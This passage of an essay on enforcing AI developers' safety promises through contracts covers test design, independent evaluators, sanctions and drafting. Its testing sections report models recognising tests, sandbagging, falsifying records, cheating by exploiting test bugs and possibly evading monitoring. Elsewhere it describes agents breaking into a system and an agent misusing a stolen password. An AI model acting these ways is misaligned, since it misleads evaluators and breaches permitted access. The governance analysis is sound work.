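Suppose a contractor could save $120,000 by spending another $100,000 of its managers' time, and doing so would cause $50,000 of damage to quality. The contractor would gain $20,000 by going ahead, but everyone together would lose $30,000.

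An AI developer could cut the staff who read its agents' logs while keeping its score on test X steady. Under a firm fixed price, which the US purchasing rules prefer, it would keep the whole saving. It would also have too little reason to improve safety beyond what the contract requires. In the economic model, a contractor who invents something better has to negotiate a higher price for it and gets only half the benefit.

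Hart and colleagues find that a government should consider doing the work itself when cost cutting does serious damage. A public employee needs approval to cut costs but also has less reason to look for improvements. Governments can't easily follow this advice for AI because they don't own the leading models, but a contract could provide part of the same control by requiring the buyer's consent before the developer reduces agreed monitoring. Competition would also help if buyers could judge a model's safety for themselves and switch to a safer one.

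### Training towards the test

AI adds problems that builders and prison companies don't have, because a developer can train a model on the test. Training on the test isn't always bad. If a test shows that a model helps people forge prescriptions, the buyer wants the developer to train that behaviour out.

Training a model on questions like those in the test may reduce its failures only on such questions. Suppose a model fails 6% of the time both on the test and in real use. After this training, it fails 0.5% of the time on the test and 5% in real use. The developer now easily meets a 2% limit, but the buyer's risk has fallen by only a sixth.

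This can happen by accident when test questions get into training data, as OpenAI found with its coding benchmark. Outsiders rarely see training data, so there is little public evidence of how often developers train towards safety tests. OpenAI describes a related risk that arises when developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests. Improving their models' scores on those tests may favour models whose misbehaviour is harder to catch.

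### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness can produce the same gap between test and real use even if the developer does nothing to encourage it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. This part came before any safety training and was meant only to make the model more capable. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

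The researchers gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. Early in the training run, the model's written reasoning mentioned being in such a test in 2% of samples. OpenAI reports that this figure rose to 20.6% by the end, although the training included no alignment tests. The figure stayed at zero on capability tests.

How much this matters to a contract depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much better it then behaves. Suppose it fails 1% of the time when it recognises the test and 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises a share q of the scenarios, the measured failure rate is

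q × 1% + (1 − q) × 5%

When q is 20.6%, the measured failure rate is 4.2%, not far from the true rate. When q is 80%, the measured rate is 1.8%, so the model would pass a 2% limit while still failing 5% of the time in real use. The 20.6% is probably an underestimate because it counts only what the model wrote down.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Over the same stretch of training, o3's rate of misbehaviour went up and down but ended close to where it began. In one test, the model was told that a high score would block its release. The test was meant to show whether it would underperform on purpose. Misbehaviour on that test rose from 1.7% of samples late in the run to 10.8% in the released model. In a test of dangerous capabilities, deliberate underperformance makes a model look safer than it is.

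A good result can be hard to interpret. On a test of whether the model would falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% late in training to 0.7% at release, and written reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The released model would meet a contractual limit of 1% on this test, but OpenAI's researchers couldn't yet tell whether it had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

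Other developers have the same problem. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports that the model's awareness of being evaluated rose during training. He also describes an experiment in which evaluation awareness rose even though the researchers had removed the training examples that mentioned it.

### Models that exploit the scoring

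A model can also get a good score without doing the task. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

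| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a contract had required extra safeguards above 12 hours, only the first method would have exempted this model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

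When METR catches a model cheating on a task, its standard method scores the attempt as a failure, which lowers the model's measured time horizon. Under a safety contract that limits the time horizon, a model that cheats more is therefore more likely to stay under the limit. Counting cheating as success is hardly better, because finding a hidden answer doesn't show that a model can do a week of skilled work. A contract could set a separate limit on cheating and require the evaluator to fix the bug that allowed it and rerun the task before estimating capability. The wording of the instructions also matters, because METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats.

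METR instead used further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement was reasonable, but it would be hard to turn into an acceptance threshold that a court could apply.

The training itself may encourage this behaviour. In another experiment with o3, OpenAI found that the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of a competing authority as training went on. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch something worse. METR might worry more about a later model that showed far less misbehaviour, because it could have learned to avoid detection. In that case, a developer whose contract rewarded fewer detected incidents would receive a bonus.

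### Undisclosed and changing tests

Secret questions are the best protection against training towards the test. An evaluator can measure the effect of such training by giving the model two equally difficult sets of questions, one that the developer has seen and one that it hasn't. In the earlier example, the model would fail about 0.5% of the first set and 5% of the second.

Test questions are hard to keep secret from a developer when the model runs on the developer's own computers. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial by Google and AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Google DeepMind researchers who wrote about the trial expect this secrecy to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

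The evaluator has to keep writing new scenarios. If each of 3,000 scenarios took an expert an hour at $100, a new set would cost $300,000 to write. A new set may also be harder than the last one, which would spoil any comparison with the previous model. The evaluator could reuse a few hundred old scenarios each time to check for this, but reused scenarios are the most likely to leak.

The buyer only needs to keep the test questions secret. A contract could publish the rules of conduct, the scoring method, the pass mark and some sample scenarios, just as people who take a driving test know the rules of the road without knowing the route. Developers could fairly object if the standard itself were secret, because they couldn't prepare for it.

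It should also publish the standard instructions given to the model, since one sentence about scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the British institute's hardest scenarios. A developer that failed because the evaluator had secretly dropped such a sentence would have a strong complaint. An expert trusted by both sides could review disputed scenarios in confidence. The buyer could give notice before changing a rule but change questions without notice.

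Secrecy helps much less with the other two problems. A model can tell that it is being tested even when the test is unfamiliar, and new scenarios introduce new bugs. Scenarios based on records of real work would be harder to recognise, but the buyer would have to share those records with the evaluator.

### Independent testers

A separate tester can stop the developer from choosing favourable settings or repeating a test until the model passes. But the tester may depend on the developer. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to models and free use of them. A developer that disliked METR's findings could presumably withhold both next time.

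METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR says this review did not change its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good working relationships with the companies affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases, METR refrained from making unflattering claims.

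But METR does criticise developers in public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticisms included the small sample and the framing of a survey about how people used the model.

A contract could protect the tester better than goodwill does. The buyer could choose the tester, guarantee its access for the whole contract and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest. The tester would also need funding. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying evaluators need "a viable business model". The buyer could pay the tester directly, or the developer could pay into a fund that the buyer controls. The developer would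 also bear the cost of any delay caused by the testing.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester sees what the model does in a test, but not the training that produced the behaviour. METR thinks pre-release tests alone cannot rule out that a model has learned to evade monitoring, because ruling that out takes deep access to internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

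The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict editorial control, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

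Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can challenge the redactions in public. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

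Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will fund Faculty's work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

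OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

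The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the evaluators "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs, which is narrower access than an employee has.

An earlier trial at OpenAI suggests that embedding outside researchers is useful but has limits. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher for three weeks in July and August. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a short summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not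 verified this.

A buyer would want the long report and a check on the repairs, but none of these arrangements is known to promise customers either one. The buyer could require both as conditions of purchase and sign its own confidentiality agreement. It could also protect the developer's employees who talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

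Embedding also takes more people than evaluators now have. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compares the six with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, and expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

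### Registered auditors

California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets independence rules for AI auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out the audits it covers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an auditor may not have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. According to CalMatters, the June version of the bill also barred auditors from seeking a job with the company during an audit.

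A firm with business ties like Accenture's to Anthropic might therefore be unable to carry out such an audit. The state can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must also describe the limitations of each audit, list the repairs needed and keep their records for at least ten years.

AB 1405 covers only audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its published framework without finding out whether the model was safe. The law also doesn't require any developer to have an audit. Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028.

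A contract could adopt California's independence rules now and apply them to a wider audit that includes tests of the model. Such an audit would cost more than a check of internal controls. The strictest reading of the rules might also exclude many of the people who know the most about frontier models, since some of them recently worked for the developers.

### Incident data from real use

Incidents in real use reveal failures that a test didn't anticipate, and the developer can't train towards them in advance. Evaluation awareness also seems less common in real use than in tests. OpenAI confirmed that its models reasoned about oversight or scoring in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's recent conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of a separate sample of ChatGPT's replies. Those rates come from different models, so they don't show which product is worse.

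The developer's count still leaves out whatever it fails to notice, but a second monitoring system gives the buyer a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose the developer's system finds 40 incidents in a month, an evaluator's system finds 30 in the same logs, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer found 12 of the evaluator's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all incidents, the total is about

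40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two systems found 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 went unnoticed. The calculation assumes the systems work independently. If both miss the same well-hidden incidents, the number unnoticed is higher.

A contract could therefore require the developer to detect a minimum share of incidents and investigate the serious ones. METR proposes that investigators read the transcripts, interview employees and study the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. All of this requires access to customers' logs, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. A buyer can consent to the use of its own logs, but a single customer may have too few incidents to estimate the share detected reliably, and by the time it has enough, the model will already have caused harm.

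## Which sanctions would make a developer comply?

Detecting a breach changes little unless the developer loses more by breaking its promise than it gains. A developer that cares only about money will comply when

p × L > G

where G is its gain from the breach, L is its loss if the buyer enforces the contract, and p is the probability of enforcement. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before it passes its safety test, and enforcement would cost the developer $200 million. At a 20% chance of enforcement, the expected loss is $40 million, so the breach pays. At 30%, the expected loss is $60 million, so it doesn't. The break-even point is 25%.

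That probability is the chance that the buyer detects a breach and then successfully enforces the contract. If the buyer detects 60% of breaches and succeeds in enforcing the contract in half of those cases, p is 30%. Delay weakens the threat further. If the developer pays the $200 million three years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, the loss is worth only about $150 million today. The expected loss at 30% is then about $45 million, which makes the breach profitable again.

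The example also assumes that the developer keeps its $50 million when the buyer catches it. If it had to give up that money too, the break-even point would fall to 20%. But American and English courts take away the profits of a breach of contract only in exceptional cases. A developer may also fear for its reputation or lose staff, which makes L larger, though a buyer can't rely on either.

### Reducing and withholding payment

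The mildest sanction is a lower fee. A contract could cut the quarterly fee by 10% if the model's measured failure rate is between 1% and 2%, and by 25% if it is higher. The evaluator's report determines the amount, the buyer deducts it from the next invoice, and the developer has a fixed time to object. The buyer doesn't have to prove any loss. But it can't deduct more than the fee, and a court may treat a very large deduction as a penalty even if the contract calls it a fee reduction.

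The buyer can also hold back part of each payment, say 20%, until the developer delivers a safety report or passes a test. It should tell the developer in writing which duty is unmet and pay promptly once the developer meets it. A buyer that withholds money without a contractual right breaches the contract, and US agencies generally owe interest on late payments.

Suspension is a stronger sanction. A standard federal stop-work clause lets an agency halt work by written order for up to 90 days while it decides whether to resume or terminate. If the work resumes, the contractor can ask for more time and money to cover the interruption. For a model already in use, suspension could mean refusing the new version and keeping the old one. The buyer would lose little by doing this, so the developer has reason to believe the buyer would do it.

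These sanctions suit small breaches. A 25% cut to a $20 million contract is $5 million, which may be enough to stop a developer from skipping part of a test to save $100,000. It would not deter a breach worth $50 million to the developer, even if the buyer were certain to impose it.

### Liquidated damages and the rule against penalties

Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties fix in advance as compensation for a particular breach. The buyer gives notice of the breach and claims the sum or deducts it from what it owes the developer. The developer can dispute the breach or argue that the sum is a penalty, which a court will not enforce.

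When a contract fixes a sum to be paid for a breach, American courts generally ask whether it was a reasonable forecast of the buyer's loss. English courts allow larger sums. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum was out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. In a case decided at the same time, it upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, although the car park's operator had lost nothing. A government buyer could argue that it has a legitimate interest in public safety, but it is unclear how large a sum this argument would support.

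US agencies have less freedom to set damages. Under the FAR's *11.501 Policy*, liquidated damages are "not punitive", and an agency may use them only where timely performance is important and the damage from delay would be hard to estimate or prove. The rate must be a reasonable forecast of the harm from delay. An agency could therefore set damages for each day that an incident report is late, but this policy gives it no basis for setting damages for a failed safety test. The law firm Cohen Seglias cites decisions in which courts and boards treated an unreasonable and excessive forecast as an unenforceable penalty.

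The rule against penalties makes it hard to set damages high enough to deter a breach. If a buyer has a 20% chance of enforcing the contract, the agreed damages have to exceed $250 million to deter a breach worth $50 million to the developer. But the buyer's loss might be only $8 million, the cost of replacing the model and checking the buyer's systems for damage. An American court would probably refuse to enforce a $250 million clause on those facts. The problem is worse for breaches that are harder to detect, because deterring them takes larger damages while the buyer's loss stays the same.

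### Bonds and escrow

Even a valid claim can take years to collect. Under a performance bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay the buyer if the developer defaults, and then recovers the money from the developer. In an escrow arrangement, the developer deposits its own money with a neutral agent. A clause could work like this:

> Before the first delivery, the Developer will deposit $200 million with the Escrow Agent. If Evaluator E certifies that the Developer has released a Model in breach of this agreement, the Developer has 30 days to challenge the certificate before the Arbitrator. The Escrow Agent will pay the deposit to the Buyer if the Developer does not challenge the certificate in that time or loses the challenge. Otherwise, the Escrow Agent will return the deposit two years after the last delivery.

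The main advantage of escrow is that it makes enforcement more likely. If escrow let the buyer in the earlier example enforce the contract after 90% of detected breaches rather than half, p would rise from 30% to 54%, and the expected loss from $60 million to $108 million.

A $200 million deposit would cost the developer $12 million a year if it could earn 10% on the money elsewhere and the escrow account pays 4%. The developer will try to add that cost to the price. A bond ties up less cash, but the issuer has to estimate the risk of a breach, as an insurer would. The FAR has traditionally barred agencies from requiring performance bonds in most cases outside construction.

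Putting the money in escrow also doesn't avoid the rule against penalties. Paying it to a fund for victims instead of the buyer would remove the buyer's reason to invent breaches, but it wouldn't make an excessive sum enforceable.

### Termination for cause

Federal agencies usually use simplified commercial terms to buy software that is also sold to the public. Under the FAR's *12.403 Termination* (2026), the contracting officer must send a cure notice before terminating such a contract for cause, unless the problem is late delivery. The section sets no minimum cure period, but the FAR's *49.607 Delinquency notices* (2026), which can serve as guidance, refers to a realistic period of ten days or more. For contracts outside the commercial rules, the FAR provides that the officer should also ask the contractor, if practicable, to show why the agency should not terminate.

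If the contractor doesn't fix the problem, the officer sends a written decision that gives the reasons and the remedies the government will seek. The contractor can then appeal to a board within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. The government's preferred remedy is to buy a similar product elsewhere and charge the first contractor the extra cost. If $60 million of work remained and a replacement cost $75 million, the contractor would owe $15 million, plus any other losses the termination caused.

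If the agency terminates for cause on weak evidence, the termination can become one for convenience, and the agency then owes the contractor money. Under a fixed-price contract worth $100 million with 40% of the work done, it would owe $40 million plus any charges resulting directly from the termination. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) warns that a proposed deadline for contractors to claim this money could lead to more disputes.

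A cure period works well for a late report but badly for an unsafe release. Under the clause about test X, a developer could release a model that had failed the test, sell it until the buyer noticed, withdraw it within ten days of the notice and keep the money. If the developer had published the model's weights, it couldn't withdraw the model. A buyer should therefore not allow a cure period for a prohibited release.

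### Exclusion from later contracts

A business customer can exclude a developer by not buying from it again. A federal agency can also debar a contractor, which generally excludes it from new contracts across the executive branch for up to three years. The agency must give notice and reasons, and the contractor has 30 days to respond. Officials may use debarment to protect the government but not to punish. Termination for cause has a less drastic consequence, which is that the contracting officer must report it and other agencies can take it into account.

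Exclusion can lose a developer far more business than one contract, but the buyer may use it for purposes other than enforcing safety commitments. The Pentagon, for example, excluded Anthropic after their dispute over limits on the use of Claude. A developer that expects to be excluded for being too strict has less reason to make firm safety promises to that buyer.

### Would a buyer really terminate?

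The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with leading AI developers had a ceiling of $200 million each. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, above $65 billion at the end of July. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gave a similar figure for OpenAI. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but if the figures are roughly right, the ceiling of one Pentagon contract is about 0.3% of either company's annualised revenue.

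Termination would cost the developer only its profit on the remaining work, which is less than the ceiling. If half of a $200 million contract remained and 40% of the price was profit, the developer would lose $40 million. Even if the buyer were certain to terminate, that is less than the $50 million gain in the earlier example. A developer with annual revenue of $65 billion could gain much more. If a new model raised that revenue by 5%, releasing it a month early would bring in about $270 million. However, losing a prominent government customer could drive away others, which might matter more to the developer than the contract itself.

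The buyer also has to want to terminate. It may have built software around the model, trained its staff to use it and spent months on security approval. If switching would cost $30 million and staying would carry expected losses of $10 million, the buyer will probably stay, and the developer can work this out too. Few companies make the most capable models, so the replacement may be no safer. It may also take months to introduce. Even in the Work Programme, where other contractors were already doing the same job, replacing one was to take a year.

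A smaller sanction can deter more than termination if the buyer is more likely to impose it. If the buyer would cut the fee by $20 million after 90% of breaches, the developer's expected loss per breach is $18 million. If the buyer would terminate after 5% of breaches, and termination would cost the developer $100 million, the expected loss is $5 million.

The buyer can make its threat to terminate more credible by preparing to switch developers. It could give a second developer a fifth of the work, keep its software compatible with both models and test the switch once a year. If this cut the cost of switching from $30 million to $8 million, termination would make sense in the example above. The buyer would pay for the duplication every year, though some federal AI terms make the developer pay part of the cost of removing a model.

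A hospital that terminates its contract stops using the model, but the developer's other customers, including any criminals among them, can keep using it. Termination also generally ends the developer's future duties to the hospital, so the hospital could lose its right to enforce the contract's ban on offering an unsafe model to other customers. A drafter can prevent this by stating that this ban, the duty to report incidents and the evaluator's access all continue for a fixed period after termination.

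### Court orders

The hospital might prefer a court order that makes the developer keep its promise. Courts usually grant such an order, called specific performance, only if money would not be an adequate remedy.

Courts are particularly reluctant to order a business to carry on an activity that they would have to supervise. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a company keep a loss-making supermarket open, although its lease required it to. In the United States, the Restatement, an influential summary of contract law, has a rule against ordering someone to perform personal services. *When Specific Performance Is the Right Remedy* (Telman, 2025) criticises that rule as a barrier to the development of the law. The rule is unlikely to cover a software company's promise to test a model, but a judge may still be unwilling to supervise months of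 red-teaming.

Courts find it easier to forbid an action than to require one. A judge can tell whether a developer has released a model much more easily than whether it has tested the model well. A clause such as "The Developer will not release the Model before it passes test X" is therefore a better basis for a court order than "The Developer will test the Model thoroughly".

### The Windfall Clause

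*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a contract about profits rather than safety, but it raises the same questions on a far larger scale. AI companies would make a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity, and they would sign before they had a serious prospect of such profits. The share they owed would rise in steps, like an income tax, as their annual profits grew relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

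| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of the $2.412 trillion in the second band and 20% of the $2.32 trillion in the third:

$24.12 billion + $464 billion = $488.12 billion

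O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a company that signed in 2019, with a 1% chance of ever owing $488 billion a year, would face an expected cost of about $650 million. Their stated assumptions seem to produce a figure closer to $1 billion, but either is small enough that a large company might agree. Once the first payment fell due, though, the company could save $488 billion a year by breaking its promise.

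Critics of the proposal argue that English courts would offer no adequate remedy. The most difficult case is a breach before the developer earns the profits. For example, the developer could sell its most promising technology to a company that has not signed the clause, and the developer's shareholders could receive shares in that company. They would still profit from the technology, but the developer would never owe a donation.

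The charity that was due to receive the donations could ask for damages. An English court would try to value the chance the charity had lost, but would award nothing if it considered that chance "remote speculation". The charity would have to persuade a judge that one part of a company might soon earn more than 1% of world output, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. If the donations would be worth $100 billion and the developer privately thought the chance was 80%, the charity's expected loss would be $80 billion, but a judge who accepted only a 1% chance would award $1 billion.

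The charity could ask for specific performance instead. But the court might refuse because it considers damages adequate for a promise to pay money. It would also refuse if the charity had given nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the developer break a contract with a third party that had acted in good faith. An injunction could stop the sale, but only if the charity found out in time.

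The argument is weaker once the company has earned the profits, because the court can then calculate what it owes without predicting anything. English courts can also look behind a company that exists only to avoid an obligation. American law may be more favourable to enforcement. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in a longer report also titled *The Windfall Clause*, argue that the promise would bind a company even if the charity gave nothing in return, because American courts have traditionally favoured promises to donate. That would make the promise enforceable in principle, but it doesn't settle how a court would value a breach before the profits arrive.

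Better drafting would help with some of these problems. The charity could promise something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's role. The longer report suggests giving the recipients a stake in the company, making the company pay their legal fees and choosing courts whose orders can be enforced in many countries. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that are not available elsewhere, so a promise of special shares may be easier to enforce than a promise of cash.

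Other drafting solutions are less convincing. An expert panel, rather than a judge, could estimate the chance of a windfall, but the developer would push for experts who thought it unlikely. The parties could also agree that a windfall is not remote speculation, but a court might strike out that term as a penalty, since it could make the developer owe billions for profits that never arrived.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that no contract is entirely safe from legal challenge, and that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. With $488 billion at stake each year, it could rationally spend $50 billion trying to avoid one year's payment if doing so raised its chance of success by more than about 10 percentage points.

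The clause might still have some value for safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses it as a response to the dangers of companies competing to build very powerful AI. A company that must share its winnings gains less by rushing, so the clause could reduce G rather than increase L, but only if companies expect to pay.

### Duties that apply before release

After a catastrophe, even a perfectly enforceable claim for damages can't bring back the dead or recover more than the developer owns. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an expected $50 billion of harm a year. But a developer worth $1 trillion could never pay more than that in damages, so the safeguard would save it an expected $5 billion a year at most. The threat of damages therefore gives the developer too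 little reason to buy the safeguard.

The contract therefore has to create duties that the developer can breach, and the buyer can enforce, while the model is still inside the company.

| Duty before release | Evidence of a breach | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Give the evaluator access to the final version | The evaluator's record of failed requests | Withhold payment |
| Run the agreed tests and hand over the results | No report by the deadline | Withhold payment, then suspend |
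| Keep a deposit in escrow | The agent's statement | Refuse delivery |
| Give 30 days' notice of a release | An announcement without notice | Claim the deposit, seek a court order |
| Do not release a model that fails | The test result and the planned date | Seek a court order |

For the last duty, the buyer would ask a court to forbid the release. O'Keefe and colleagues set out Delaware's test for a permanent injunction when asking whether a shareholder could block donations. The claimant must win the underlying case, and show that it would suffer harm that money could not fairly repair and that the balance of fairness favours an order. The court can consider harm to the public and to innocent third parties. The claimant also needs a "reasonable apprehension" of a future wrong, for which a failed test run by an independent evaluator would be much better evidence than a general fear of AI.

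The second requirement may be the hardest, because the buyer has to show that it would suffer irreparable harm if the developer sold the model to somebody else. In the contract, both parties can agree that a prohibited release would cause such harm. Delaware courts have often given weight to terms like this, though a judge could still refuse the order. The 30 days' notice gives the buyer time to ask for a temporary order while the court considers the case. If the developer released the model despite an order, the court could punish it for contempt.

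OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a ban on release would not have prevented it. A buyer worried about this kind of accident would need the developer to accept duties on how it contains its agents from the first day of testing, probably before the buyer knows which model it will receive.

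## How can contract terms keep up with changing models?

A buyer that signs a contract before the model exists has to write terms for something neither side can describe yet. Government contracts also often last a long time. A contract on the US government's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of commercial suppliers with terms agreed in advance, normally runs for five years, and the government can then extend it three times, by five years each time.

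AI changes much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, and the lead on that index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. That is about once every seven weeks, or 36 times in five years. A new leader may be only slightly better than the last, so this partly reflects how close the competition is. Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, gives a better idea of the speed. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected many of the problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. If a buyer had signed a five-year contract in July 2025 and chosen a score of 50% as a distant warning sign, a model would have passed it with almost four years of the contract left.

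A target can also become irrelevant because people start using models differently. A clause written for a chatbot might allow harmful text in response to no more than 0.5% of the prompts in a test. Two years later, the buyer gives an agent access to its computers and asks it to fix a slow database. The agent finds an employee's password, uses it to enter a system it isn't allowed to use, and reports that the database is working again. Both the request and the reply are harmless, so the agent could do this every day and still meet the target. Adding "or actions" to the clause wouldn't help much, because the test contains only prompts and gives the agent nothing to act on. The clause may define the model by its weights, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its permissions and the other agents it works with.

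### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Economists call a contract that doesn't cover every situation an incomplete contract. In the theory developed by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), the owner of an asset holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide anything the contract leaves open. The owner can do as it likes or ask the other side to pay for a different choice. A developer owns its model, so if the contract doesn't mention agents, the developer normally decides which agents to offer and how to test them.

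Suppose a new test for agents would cost the developer $4 million and be worth $10 million to the buyer. If the contract doesn't require the test, the buyer has to pay the developer between $4 million and $10 million to run it, or $7 million if they split the gain equally. If the contract lets the buyer reject any agent that hasn't passed a test of the buyer's choosing, the developer pays the $4 million itself, provided the sale is worth more than that. The developer runs the test under either contract, but with an equal split it is $7 million better off under the first.

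How they split the gain depends on what each could do without the other. If working together is worth V, the buyer's best alternative is worth b and the developer's is worth d, equal bargaining gives the buyer

b + ½(V − b − d)

With V at $100 million, b at $10 million and d at $50 million, the buyer gets $30 million and the developer $70 million. If a second developer is ready to take over, raising b to $40 million, the buyer gets $45 million. A buyer that the developer can easily replace, and that has no other developer to turn to, should therefore expect to lose most arguments about new safety terms.

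Expecting a bad renegotiation can also stop a party from investing. Suppose the buyer could spend $6 million on software that adds $10 million of value, but only with this developer's model. If the developer can reopen the price afterwards and take half the gain, the buyer gets $5 million and loses $1 million overall. A right to keep using the current version at the current price would solve this, but it would also let the buyer keep running a model with faults that the developer has since fixed.

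Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1999) objected that the parties don't need to describe future events if they can foresee how much each might gain or lose. In principle, they could agree on a procedure that gives each a reason to report those amounts honestly. Such a procedure seems hard to apply to AI safety, since neither a developer nor a buyer can put a reliable value on avoiding a catastrophe.

### Drafting for change

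The simplest answer is a short contract. A one-year term lets the buyer replace the test every year, but if the parties take six months to negotiate it, the test is 18 months old by the time the contract ends. That is longer than FrontierMath Tier 4 took to go from very hard to nearly solved. The buyer must also negotiate each renewal, and it depends more on the model each time. An option to extend the contract on the same terms avoids that negotiation but keeps the old test.

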